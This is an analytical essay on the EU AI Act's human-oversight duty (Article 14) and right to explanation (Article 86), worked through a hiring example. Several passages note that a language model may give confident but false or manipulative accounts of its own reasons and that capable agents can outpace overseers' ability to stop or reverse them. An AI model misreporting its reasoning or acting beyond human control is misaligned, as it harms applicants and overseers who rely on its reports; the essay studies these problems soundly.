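Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives a reason to prefer grounds to causes. His example is a consumer who is refused a loan by a bank that used a credit-scoring model. Software might explain the score by reporting that the applicant's age, 55, contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that the bank would have approved the loan if he had been 50 or younger. Górski argues that such methods mainly serve developers who want to improve a model. In studies he cites, people who saw a text with the most influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret it. The consumer also cannot learn from the 40% figure whether the bank was entitled to count his age at all.

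Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. Intuition or bias may influence a judge, but the judgment has to set out the facts and the law and argue from them to the result, not describe what happened in the judge's brain. Górski wants the bank to justify its decision in the same way, with the facts of the applicant's case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them. He also cites data protection guidelines under which a company should explain which categories of data it used, why they were relevant and how it used them in the decision. A company can do this without examining the model's internal workings.

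This works well for credit because the law restricts what a lender may consider. Under Article 18(3) of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, a lender must base its creditworthiness assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The lender could write, for example, that an applicant with an income of €2,100 a month and commitments of €1,600 cannot pay an instalment of €600. The applicant can check the figures, dispute them or apply for a smaller loan without knowing how the model calculated the score.

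This view works less well for hiring. Private employers are largely free to choose their own criteria, and equality law mainly prohibits certain ones. A court therefore has less basis for testing a reason such as "insufficient leadership experience".

Górski would accept only part of this view. He rejects what he calls narrow interpretations of the right to explanation, and wants consumers to get legal reasons as well as a technical explanation, in a form they can act on. He also thinks Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because under Article 86(3) the separate right to explanation in Article 18(8) of the Directive applies instead. Applying his argument to Article 86 and to job applicants extends it beyond what he claims.

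Górski's comparison with expert witnesses makes the view more demanding. A judge who lacks specialist knowledge consults an expert, whose opinion does not bind a Polish court. Courts rarely depart from the expert's opinion in practice, but a judgment cannot simply say that the expert decided the matter. Górski expects the same of a bank that uses a score. By his standard, an employer could not tell an applicant only that the system had recommended against her, because it would need its own reason for rejecting her.

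### How Austria's guidance tells companies to answer

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), by Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, is the Austrian social affairs ministry's guide for companies. The guide is not binding and warns that courts may not adopt its recommendations.

Under the guide, a company should explain in plain language what the system did, such as analysing data or making a preselection. It should rate the system's contribution to the decision as low, medium or high, and say whether a person could correct the result and whether anyone did. It should also list the data it used about the affected person, the most important criteria and their weights, and the decision's main effects on her. The company only has to describe roughly how the system works, not explain the code. The guide also recommends naming the responsible person or department, the legal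 or contractual basis, and the right to complain to the market surveillance authority. It adopts the GDPR's one-month deadline.

Most of this fits the view. The guide accepts that probably nobody can fully explain all the parameters in a complex model, and its test for an explanation is whether the affected person can use it to exercise her rights.

This view does not account for the weighting of criteria. Under the guide, a company should explain, for example, how far gender, place of residence or the last bank statement influenced a decision about a mobile phone contract. A company with a points-based scoring system can look this up. An employer that uses a language model has no table showing how much weight a career break carried relative to a qualification. The employer can report how the recruiter weighed them, if she did, but the model may have weighed them differently.

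### A letter to the rejected applicant

Suppose the applicant wanted a job as a customs clerk. The recruiter read her application, confirmed the model's recommendation against her and wrote down a reason at the time. On the narrow reading, the employer could send the letter below.

| Sentence in the letter | Can the employer verify it? |
|---|---|
| We used an AI system that runs on a large language model to compare your application with the job description. | Yes, from the vendor's contract and the system's logs |
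| The system recommended that we not invite you to an interview. | Yes, from the logs |
| Our recruiter saw this recommendation, read your application and could have overridden the system. | Mostly. The logs may show that she had the file open for six minutes, but not how carefully she read it |
| The post requires three years' experience with customs declarations. | Yes, from the job advertisement |
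| Your CV shows fourteen months. | Yes, from the CV |
| The recruiter rejected your application for this reason. | Partly. Her note shows the reason she gave, but not whether she would have rejected the application without the recommendation |
| We did not invite anyone with less than three years' experience. | Yes, if it checks the file of everyone it invited |
| If we have missed any relevant experience, send us evidence within a month and the recruiter will look at your application again. | This is a promise, which the employer can keep |
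| You can also complain to the market surveillance authority. | Yes, from Article 85 of the Act |

The applicant can use the letter even though it doesn't describe anything that happened inside the model. For example, she might reply that the employer overlooked her two years at a freight company, where she filled in customs declarations every day.

The employer should not add that her sex, age and ethnic origin played no part, because nothing in its file can confirm it. It also cannot verify a statement about how much weight the model gave to her experience, which the Austrian guide would call for. It could ask the model, but a language model's account of its own reasons may not be true, though researchers can test whether it is.

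### When true reasons hide the cause

Suppose the model recommended against this applicant because she had taken two years off to look after a child, and the recruiter, after seeing the recommendation, looked for a shortcoming and found one. Every sentence in the letter that the employer can fully verify would still be true. The applicant would learn that she had too little experience, but not that the career break had counted against her, so the letter would give her no reason to suspect sex discrimination.

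The main objection to this view is that reasons assembled after the output may only rationalise it. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* makes this objection in its title, and an employer and an applicant it has rejected are clearly in such a context. Language models make the problem worse because, as Górski notes, they could turn the data on a case into a "seemingly convincing" justification. Because they sometimes invent facts, he proposes adding a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge. Those rules might catch a false reason, but not a true one that had nothing to do with the outcome.

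Supporters of this view reply that people can test a reason without knowing where it came from. They can check whether the job really needed three years' experience, whether the applicant had less, and whether the employer held everyone to the same requirement. If the employer invited a man with ten months' experience to interview, the reason fails, whatever happened inside the model. If it invited nobody with less than three years, it would have rejected her even without the career break. Human decision-makers also have hidden motives, and courts have long judged them largely by the reasons they give.

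This reply works when the employer applies a fixed requirement, but it fails when the employer has to choose between qualified people. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants meet every stated requirement, and the employer has 40 interview slots. Half of the 200 have had a career break. The employer invites 35 of the 100 applicants without a break and five of the 100 with one. It can give each of the 95 rejected applicants with a break a true reason, such as less experience, no management experience or not knowing the employer's software, because almost every CV is weaker than some other CV in some respect. But some of the invited applicants have the same weaknesses. The success rate of 5% for applicants with a break, against 35% for those without, suggests that the break was what mattered.

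Nobody could detect this from a single letter. Somebody would have to check the system as a whole by comparing results across all the applicants. The rejected applicant cannot do that, because Article 86 gives her an explanation of her own case but no access to other applicants' files.

The comparison with a judge is also weak here. Both sides argue their case before a judge rules, and a court of appeal can check the reasons against the record. But the employer chooses which facts go into its letter, and the applicant may never see the others. The employer also risks little if it chooses badly. According to Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center, the Act sets no direct penalty for breaching Article 86, though compensation may be available under national law.

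Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, give another reason to doubt that ordinary grounds are enough. They agree that the right is inspired mainly by the right to a reasoned decision in administrative law. But a private company does not generally owe anyone reasons for a human decision, so something about the machine has to justify the new right. They point to its combination of opacity, reliance on correlations, and bias, which leaves the affected person knowing far less than the organisation. They warn that an explanation without causal reasoning may leave that person unable to contest the decision.

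Apart from the sentences on the system's role, the customs clerk's letter would read the same if the employer had used no AI. A defender of the narrow reading can answer that the system's role is all the employer must explain about the AI. That is a fair reading of Article 86(1), but it is hard to reconcile with recital 171, under which the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. The applicant could use the letter to dispute the employer's account of her experience, but it gives her no basis for a discrimination claim.

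### The recruiter has to have reasons

The letter is honest only because the recruiter read the application and had a reason for rejecting it. Article 14 may not guarantee that a recruiter does this. In its guide, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center interprets the article as requiring only general supervision of the system, not a detailed examination of each decision. The guide gives no argument for this interpretation, but it is plausible because Article 14 mentions checking every output only for biometric identification.

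An employer might then have the recruiter monitor rejection rates and read only one application in ten. No human would have a reason for rejecting any applicant whose application went unread. If such an applicant asked why she was rejected and the employer came up with a reason afterwards, it would be false to say that the recruiter had rejected her for that reason.

An employer therefore cannot rely on the least demanding reading of both articles at once. If nobody reviews individual applications, the only grounds for a rejection are in the model, and the employer cannot report them. To avoid having to explain the model, the employer needs a person who decides each case on grounds she can state.

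This need not take as long as it might seem. The model could flag the applications that don't meet a stated requirement, and the recruiter could confirm each gap in about a minute. If the model flags 800 of the 1,000 applications and she spends five minutes on each of the other 200, the work takes about 30 hours a month, compared with 83 if she spends five minutes on every application.

A model that predicts applicants' job performance better than the recruiter would be a harder case. Suppose it uses dozens of small cues in a CV to predict that an applicant will struggle in the job, and it is usually right. The recruiter reads the same CV and sees nothing wrong. If she follows the recommendation, she has no reason of her own to give the applicant. If she rejects people only when she can state a reason, she will override many correct recommendations, and the employer will lose much of the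 benefit of the model's greater accuracy.

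## The view that both duties fail when nobody can follow the system

When a model marks down a CV and the recruiter sees nothing wrong with it, she can override the model, but she has no good reason to if the model is usually right. On a more sceptical view of the law, both duties fail in this case. The recruiter cannot oversee a system whose mistakes she does not recognise, and her employer cannot explain a rejection when nobody knows the grounds for it. The argument concerns highly capable systems, which match or outperform their overseers at the task and reach answers in ways the overseers cannot follow. Few authors make the whole argument. Most of the case about the oversight duty in Article 14 comes from researchers on oversight, and most of the case about the right to explanation in Article 86 comes from critics of such rights.

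### What an overseer needs

Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't define "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose a definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

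Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer whose stop button does not work has none. For a tool that recommends which students a university should admit, the ability to override the output and report problems to the provider might be enough. Epistemic access is having enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which is difficult for an overseer who is exhausted or so bored that her mind wanders. An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly lacks them, however well he understands the system.

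A better model does not disable the recruiter's override button or make her less conscientious, but it does make it harder for her to know when to use the button. Suppose the model judges 95% of applicants correctly, the recruiter alone would judge 80% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 applications, the results would be:

| | Recruiter right | Recruiter wrong |
|---|---|---|
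| Model right | 760 | 190 |
| Model wrong | 40 | 10 |

She and the model disagree about 230 applicants. If she overrides the model every time, she corrects 40 mistakes but introduces 190, so the total number of mistakes rises from 50 to 200. If she never overrides it, all 50 mistakes remain. To improve on the model, she needs some way, such as following its reasoning, to tell the 40 cases it got wrong from the 190 it got right.

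She may also catch a mistake because she has information the model lacks. She might recognise an invented qualification, or know that a respected college changed its name last year. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight. She therefore keeps some epistemic access, but not to mistakes that look just like good recommendations. These probably make up a growing share of all mistakes as models improve, since developers can fix the obvious ones first.

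The other conditions can weaken later. Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely with a reliable system, because people can rationally turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for some time, they may become careless, which can affect both their self-control and their intentions. Checking everything has its own drawbacks. In a workshop described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 test answers. Those who tried to check every answer found it ineffective and frustrating.

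Sterz and colleagues also connect effectiveness with blame, arguing that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A recruiter who could not recognise a mistake is therefore not morally responsible for confirming it, although the employer's records will show that she confirmed it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that Article 14 may create "moral crumple zones", jobs whose holders take the blame for systems they barely control.

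### When the system acts by itself

The model in this example only makes recommendations, so nothing happens until the recruiter confirms one. An AI agent might reject the applicant before the recruiter has seen her CV.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that Article 14(4) presupposes a form of control that is hard to establish over agents. In their view, it rests on the naive assumptions that providers can make a system's behaviour understandable to overseers in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. Agents can work at superhuman speed and scale, sometimes alongside other agents, and people have a limited understanding of how they reason. For an automatic kill-switch, somebody must specify the triggers in advance, which is often impossible when an agent meets new situations. A rollback requires a safe earlier state to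 return to, and there may be none once the agent has done something irreversible.

Gardhouse and colleagues imagine an agent that manages an entire recruitment process. Suppose it reads 1,000 applications overnight, emails 900 rejections and books 100 interviews. A week later, the recruiter discovers that the agent misread the licence requirement. She can write to the people it wrongly rejected, but some may have accepted other jobs.

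The employer could prevent this by making the agent hold every email until the recruiter approves it. That would cost money and, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, such oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. Accepting the delay would solve the problem of speed, but it would not help a recruiter who still could not tell a good rejection from a bad one after an hour with the file.

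Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not require deployers to implement them. This seems too pessimistic, because the provider's instructions must describe those measures and deployers must follow the instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this general duty to follow instructions clearly extends to complex oversight mechanisms, and a court may have to decide whether it does.

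### The five abilities, one at a time

A highly capable system affects the five abilities in Article 14(4) differently.

Point (a) covers understanding the system's capacities and limitations, and monitoring it for anomalies. The recruiter can still do much of this. She can learn the model's general weaknesses from test results, and she would notice if it gave every applicant the same score. But she would miss a wrong rejection that looked like any other. Such mistakes are hard for anyone to find in hiring, because the employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

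She can still meet point (b), awareness of automation bias, as it is worded, but this helps her little. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes an accuracy-trust paradox, in which people trust an accurate system more and so become less likely to detect its failures. In the example above, the model is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements, so deferring to it is usually sensible. She cannot tell when she is deferring too much just from knowing about the bias.

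She can still do what point (c) requires, correctly interpret the output, only if "interpret" is read narrowly, so that she has to know what a score means but not what produced it. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding the input can be just as important, and Article 14(4) does not mention it. If the screen showed her that the model had received only the first page of a CV, she could catch that mistake without following any of the model's reasoning.

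The recruiter keeps the power in point (d) to disregard or override a recommendation, though an agent may act before she can use it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring a human who is able to override, not just one who is present, and says that ability is hard for a regulator to verify. The employer's logs would not be enough to verify it, because a month without overrides could mean either that the model made no mistakes or that the recruiter missed them all.

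Stopping the system under point (e) is easy when it only makes recommendations, because the recruiter can close the program and read the CVs herself. An agent must come to a halt "in a safe state", which is harder if it has already sent half the rejections or, in a benefits office, stopped half the payments.

### Why an explanation might fail too

The argument against Article 86 concerns a mismatch between legal and machine reasoning rather than speed. In *An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), Engelfriet calls rights to explanation a reassuring but ultimately misleading response to this mismatch. A legal explanation assumes that somebody can identify what caused the decision and that this cause can justify it. Engelfriet argues that most modern machine-learning systems cannot meaningfully provide either the cause or the justification. For example, a model might mark an applicant down because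 her CV resembles those of people who soon left similar jobs. Even if the pattern is real, the employer may not be entitled to hold it against her.

Engelfriet considers whether two technical methods can close the gap between a statistical inference and a legitimate decision, and concludes that neither can. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the result, for example that the system would have recommended the applicant if she had had one more year of experience. A contrastive explanation describes why the system produced one result rather than another, for example why it preferred a different candidate. Engelfriet proposes a four-part framework, the "legitimacy bridge", for assessing whether an explanation is legally adequate, and still considers explanations useful for auditing systems.

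This underrates how much a counterfactual can help the applicant. A counterfactual showing that the model would have recommended her if she had not taken a career break would not justify the rejection, but it could be the most useful sentence in the employer's letter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a more practical test, under which even an accurate account of what influenced the result is meaningful only if the person can use it to contest, correct or object.

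Górski also wants a justification rather than an account of causes, but expects the organisation to supply it. Engelfriet's argument therefore defeats Article 86 only if the justification has to come from the model. The argument is weak when the recruiter had her own reason for the decision, but much stronger when she deferred to a model she believed was better than her, as a sensible recruiter often would with a highly capable system.

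In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Yampolskiy (2019) argues more generally that advanced systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the accurate explanations. His example is a neural network that uses 100 facts about a mortgage applicant. Listing all 100 with their weights would be useless to the applicant, but naming only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed.

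Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If an explanation is a shortened version of the model and data behind a decision, some decisions have no complete explanation. This proves little about hiring, because it does not show that the model and data behind any particular rejection are impossible to shorten, and Article 86 requires only the "main elements" of a decision.

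Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* points out that genuine explanations leave things out. A driver can truthfully explain that the engine stalled because he forgot to press the clutch pedal, without describing the engine's mechanics and chemistry.

Not pressing the clutch explains the stall because pressing it would have kept the engine running, and some rejections have a similar cause. Suppose a model adds up 100 details of a CV and an applicant misses the threshold by ten points. If a missing certificate took off twelve points, the employer can name it as the reason. But if the two details that lowered her score most took off only three points and two, she could fix both and still be five points short. A letter that named those two might state their weights correctly, but it would mislead her about why she was rejected. Yampolskiy's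 objection therefore applies to decisions that depend on many small details, and how many hiring decisions are like that is an empirical question.

A language model will write a confident explanation whether or not it is true. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) warns that language models could produce explanations that manipulate the people who receive them. An applicant given a persuasive but false reason may be worse off than one given no reason, because she may drop a good claim.

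Some philosophers doubt the right to explanation for reasons that do not depend on advanced AI. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that what people want from explanations is difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and recommends evaluating outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg find a general right to explanation often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to a summary of their work by the research group MINT, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

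### Whether the model's developer should carry the weight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) asks what happens when effective human oversight is impossible. One answer is to rely on duties on the company that trained the model. AI safety researchers have long wanted such duties in the Act, but they rarely go on to conclude in print that individual rights cannot scale to the most advanced systems.

The Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, comes close to part of this view. In 2023, Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models, the large models on which other products run, from the Act. The institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replied that "Controls begin upstream, not downstream", because choices made while building a model shape every later use. It accepted that deployers would still have to deal with risks specific to their own use, and did not discuss rights to explanation.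 In the institute's position paper, *AI Act Trilogue*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted most responsibility to fall on the builders of general-purpose systems, who have the money and knowledge to comply. But they kept a role for human oversight, and wanted deployers to suspend a system that presented a risk and report the event to its provider.

AI ethics researchers made a similar demand. AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* objected to placing sole responsibility on downstream actors that lack "the resources, access, and ability to mitigate all risks". According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru were among those who led the brief.

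Other proposals don't draw the inference either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises regulation based on how people use AI but accepts that it has a place. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Dario Amodei wants governments to be legally able to block dangerous deployments. He has also written that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in areas such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explainable decisions. He concludes that developers need better ways to see inside their models, which would make explanations possible instead of replacing them. The Effective Altruism Forum post attacks Article 14 most directly, but its preferred remedy is for institutions to justify and evaluate the systems they use, subject to democratic review.

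The missing inference also depends on duties on developers protecting the rejected applicant, which is doubtful under the present Act. Gardhouse and colleagues note that equity-related concerns such as discrimination are not among the specified systemic risks that necessarily trigger heightened duties for model makers. The model's developer also knows nothing about the applicant's case. Demková objects on MediaLaws that Article 86 binds the deployer and leaves out the provider. A remedy could therefore keep the individual right and add the provider's knowledge to it, which would be a smaller change than abolishing the right.

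### Older models and human experts

If nobody can oversee what they cannot follow, many practices people already accept seem unacceptable too. Banks used opaque scoring models before large language models existed, and hospital managers supervise surgeons whose judgement they could not reproduce.

Whether this argument applies to older models depends on how good they were. A loan officer who could not follow a scoring model but judged applicants as well as it did could still offer a useful second opinion. Opacity matters most when the system is also better than its overseer. Some older systems already were, and Sterz and colleagues mention medical diagnosis as a field where people typically oversee systems built to outperform them. Sceptics should accept that their argument applies there too.

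Human experts are a harder case for sceptics. Yampolskiy himself calls people "black boxes" and cites split-brain experiments, in which patients make up explanations for actions they have already taken. The hospital manager still has some control over the surgeon. She can compare complication rates, ask another surgeon to review a case, and suspend a surgeon with poor results. Almost none of this requires her to follow the surgeon's reasoning during an operation.

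The comparison shows that people can control experts they do not understand, but the manager relies on records from many operations and on reviewers as skilled as the surgeon. A recruiter with one CV and one recommendation has neither. Her employer could give her similar evidence, such as outcome statistics or a second model's opinion, though a second model trained on similar data might make the same mistakes.

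### What "appropriate and proportionate" can excuse

A provider can also reply that Article 14(4) requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". But that phrase does not qualify Article 14(1), which Sterz and colleagues read as setting a minimum level of effectiveness that the measures must reach together. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting human oversight and other controls to the risk, and adjusting them can increase a provider's duties as well as reduce them. For example, an agent that rejects applicants by itself needs more oversight than a tool that advises a recruiter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that Article 14 requires the form of oversight to match each action an agent takes, and finds that no existing runtime infrastructure can do this.

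The provider has a better argument from the aim of oversight, which is to "prevent or minimise" risks. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. If the model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 and the recruiter catches five without adding any, she has reduced the risk. A sceptic who claims that oversight fails completely would have to show that she catches none, and the sceptic's argument doesn't establish this.

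But Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, so the risk depends on who is affected by the mistakes as well as how many there are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants have had a career break, and 40 of the model's 50 mistakes are wrongful rejections of people in that group. The model is still 95% accurate overall, but it wrongly rejects 40% of the applicants with a break. Even if the recruiter's five corrections are all for people in that group, 35 remain wrongly rejected, and each of their files may look to her like an ordinary rejection.

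## The view that a system nobody can explain should not be used for these decisions

Some readers of the law think that if the recruiter cannot tell 35 wrongful rejections from ordinary ones, the employer should have to stop using the model to reject people. The employer chose the model, could have found out beforehand that nobody can follow its reasoning, and saves money by using it, while the applicant could neither choose nor refuse it. On this view, an employer that cannot explain a rejection or oversee the system properly has a reason to use a different one.

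Other legal duties apply even when a company's software cannot meet them. A company whose bookkeeping software cannot produce a balance sheet still has to file one, so it buys other software. Accepting opacity as an excuse would also give employers that want to avoid explaining their decisions a reason to choose the hiring tool they are least able to explain.

The bookkeeping comparison works because other software can do the same job, but there may be no substitute for a highly capable model. Perhaps for that reason, few authors argue for excluding opaque systems from these decisions entirely. Most ask for explanations that would be hard to get from one.

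### What BEUC asked for

In its position paper of 28 January 2026, the consumer organisation BEUC asked the EU for guidelines on Article 86. It wants explanations to let people recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide what to do about it. For example, a job applicant should be able to tell whether the employer failed to inform her about the AI system, whether anyone effectively oversaw it, and whether it used biased data. The explanation should also help her use other laws, such as those against sex or age discrimination.

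BEUC wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the personal data and other inputs it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. An employer that uses a language model cannot reliably supply the last of these.

The paper also recommends that deployers explain significant automated decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that believes it owes no explanation should have to justify its refusal within a short, fixed time. The guidelines should set out a process in which a person first asks for an explanation, then complains to an authority if the answer suggests a breach. If guidelines are not enough, BEUC would consider new legislation.

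BEUC expects scrutiny to deter companies from using unfair criteria and to encourage them to adopt more accountable systems. It does not ask for a ban on opaque systems, but its standard could exclude some of them in practice. An employer that cannot explain how the model reached an outcome fails the standard every time it answers an applicant. It would have to change the system or have the recruiter decide for her own reasons. BEUC does not draw this conclusion or discuss what a deployer should do when nobody can produce the explanation.

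Its standard also relies heavily on the deployer's honesty. An employer that knows its model is biased has little reason to admit it in a letter to someone who might sue.

### Explainability by design

Dirutigliano and Baldini argue that a right to explanation depends on developers building explainability into a system's architecture. If they don't, nobody can get an explanation out of it later. The paper uses a distinction from the researcher Jenna Burrell between three sources of opacity. A company may keep a system's workings secret, only specialists may be able to understand them, or the system may be too complex for any human to understand. Disclosure can end secrecy and training can help with a lack of expertise, but neither makes a large language model's reasoning easy to follow, so an organisation that needs to follow it has to choose a different design.

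Loredan, in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design*, applies a similar argument to data protection law. Article 25 of the GDPR requires organisations to build data protection into their processing from the time they choose the means of processing. An employer's duty therefore begins before the model processes any CVs. If the employer later pleads that an explanation is technically impossible, the impossibility results from its own choice. Loredan concludes that such a plea would conflict with Article 25.

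This is probably the best legal argument for exclusion, but it comes from the GDPR, and the AI Act has no equivalent clause for deployers. Article 25 of the GDPR requires only measures that are "appropriate" given the cost, the risk and the state of the art. An employer could argue that the state of the art offers no reliable way to explain a language model. Critics could reply that the state of the art also includes simpler models, which is persuasive if one of them can do the job.

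European guidance is divided on whether such systems are acceptable. According to Loredan, the European Data Protection Supervisor has called AI systems that obscure the logic behind decisions "unacceptable". But the European Commission's expert group on AI suggested that organisations could still use black-box systems, relying on traceability, auditability and transparency as safeguards when they cannot explain a particular output.

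### Whether the Act supports exclusion

The best support in the Act for excluding systems nobody can explain is Article 14(1), which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them. Article 16(a), in the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, makes the provider responsible for meeting this requirement. If nobody can effectively oversee a hiring system, its provider cannot lawfully sell it for hiring, however accurate it is. However, neither Article 14 nor Article 86 expressly bans opaque models, and Article 5 does not include them in its list of prohibited practices.

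An authority would still have to show that oversight fails. Opacity alone does not prove this, because a recruiter who cannot follow the model's reasoning may catch some of its mistakes.

Article 86 gives weaker support. Its duty to explain has no exception for systems that nobody can explain, but it does not expressly ban their use. Under Article 26(8), by contrast, public authorities that find that a high-risk system is missing from the EU database "shall not use that system".

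The July 2026 amendments also count against a general ban. They added Annex XIV, which lists the types of AI system that an outside body can be authorised to assess. One entry covers generative AI systems, including those that run on general-purpose models, and another mentions agentic AI. Creating these categories would be odd if no such system could ever comply. The categories do not show that a particular hiring system complies, though. Article 43(2) lets providers of hiring systems carry out their own conformity assessment, so no outside body has to check before the sale whether a recruiter can oversee the system.

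Article 2(11) lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers than the Act's, and allow collective agreements that do the same. A country could therefore try to ban opaque models from decisions on promotion or dismissal. It is less clear that "workers" includes job applicants.

The Act therefore supports a narrower rule than a ban on opaque models. An employer may use a language model if the recruiter can effectively oversee it and the employer can state its grounds for each decision. An employer that cannot meet both conditions should stop using the model for that decision.

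### What an authority can do

Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to believe somebody has breached the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work. Article 85 does not entitle the applicant to a ruling on her own case or require the authority to obtain an explanation for her.

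The authority has much stronger powers over the system. Article 79 requires it to evaluate any system that it has sufficient reason to think endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaches the Act, the authority must order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A recall can mean disabling a system that employers already use. If the company does not act, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting or prohibiting the system on the national market. Under Article 82, it can also demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk.

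Article 77 could help an applicant who suspects discrimination, because it lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documents through the market surveillance authority. If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, these bodies can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. An equality body could learn much more from these tests than the applicant could from her letter.

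If the employer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present such a risk, Article 26(5) requires the employer itself to inform the provider and the authority and to suspend use. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a deployer to give up a system, but the duty depends on a risk, not on opacity as such.

### Fines for each breach

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the limit is the lower figure. A large group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and a small firm with a turnover of €4 million could face one of up to €120,000. These fines cover most of the duties discussed here, but not Article 86.

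| Breach | Who is liable | Maximum fine set by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a system that people cannot effectively oversee (Article 14) | Provider | €15 million or 3% |
| Assigning oversight to somebody without the necessary competence, training or authority (Article 26(2)) | Deployer | €15 million or 3% |
| Not telling people that they are subject to the system (Article 26(11)) | Deployer | €15 million or 3% |
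| Not explaining a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | None in most cases; national law decides |

Member states can still penalise a breach of Article 86, because Article 99(1) requires them to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act. The amount may differ between countries. As a result, an employer that never tells applicants about its AI system risks the 3% fine, while one that tells them and then refuses to explain its decisions risks only what national law provides. Under the GDPR, by contrast, breaching a person's right of access can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover. Each member state also decides how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a benefits office might not face a fine.

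The July amendments created an exception. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying model. It can impose the higher fines for any infringement, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". But it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. An AI laboratory that screened its job applicants with its own product could therefore face a 3% fine for failing to explain a rejection, while an ordinary employer using the same product would not, even though its applicants need the explanation just as much.

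Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of groups of consumers, because Article 110 adds the AI Act to the EU directive on representative actions. This could help loan applicants, but a job applicant is probably not acting as a consumer.

Fines for breaching Articles 14 and 26 cannot begin until those duties apply in December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the deferral of these duties as the most consequential change in the amendments.

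### Whether the applicant has a real remedy

In a post on MediaLaws, Demková criticises Article 86 for leaving out the provider. She also argues that it gives people no adequate remedy, since the right to complain adds little. She proposes reading Article 86 as requiring deployers to consult providers. For example, an immigration officer who gets a hit in ETIAS might ask the EU border agency Frontex how the algorithm contributed to it. For public authorities, she would combine Article 86 with their existing duty to give reasons, so that courts can review their decisions properly.

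Consulting the provider helps only if the provider knows the answer, and the vendor of a hiring system that runs on a language model may not. The authority would then have to accept unexplained rejections or try to make the employer stop using the system to reject applicants. Demková's criticism makes excluding such systems from these decisions more attractive when the provider cannot explain the results, though she does not argue for exclusion.

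The applicant would also find it hard to get the authority to act. Its powers to withdraw a system are better suited to a breach of Article 14 than to a single unanswered request for an explanation under Article 86. To show that oversight fails, she would need evidence about the recruiter's work and other people's applications, which the employer holds. A refusal to explain might give the authority a reason to investigate, especially if it received fifty similar complaints about the same product.

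### Whether exclusion would make decisions worse

The main objection to excluding such systems is that employers and banks might replace an accurate system with a worse one. Dirutigliano and Baldini warn that pressure to use interpretable models, whose steps a person can follow, could drive developers away from state-of-the-art systems. They give the example of Corti, a black-box tool that analyses emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. If it misses one, they argue, the caller is no worse off than without the tool, so accuracy may matter more than explainability. This assumes the operator does not pay less attention because the tool is monitoring the call. Even so, it would be hard to defend banning a life-saving tool on the grounds that nobody can explain its alerts.

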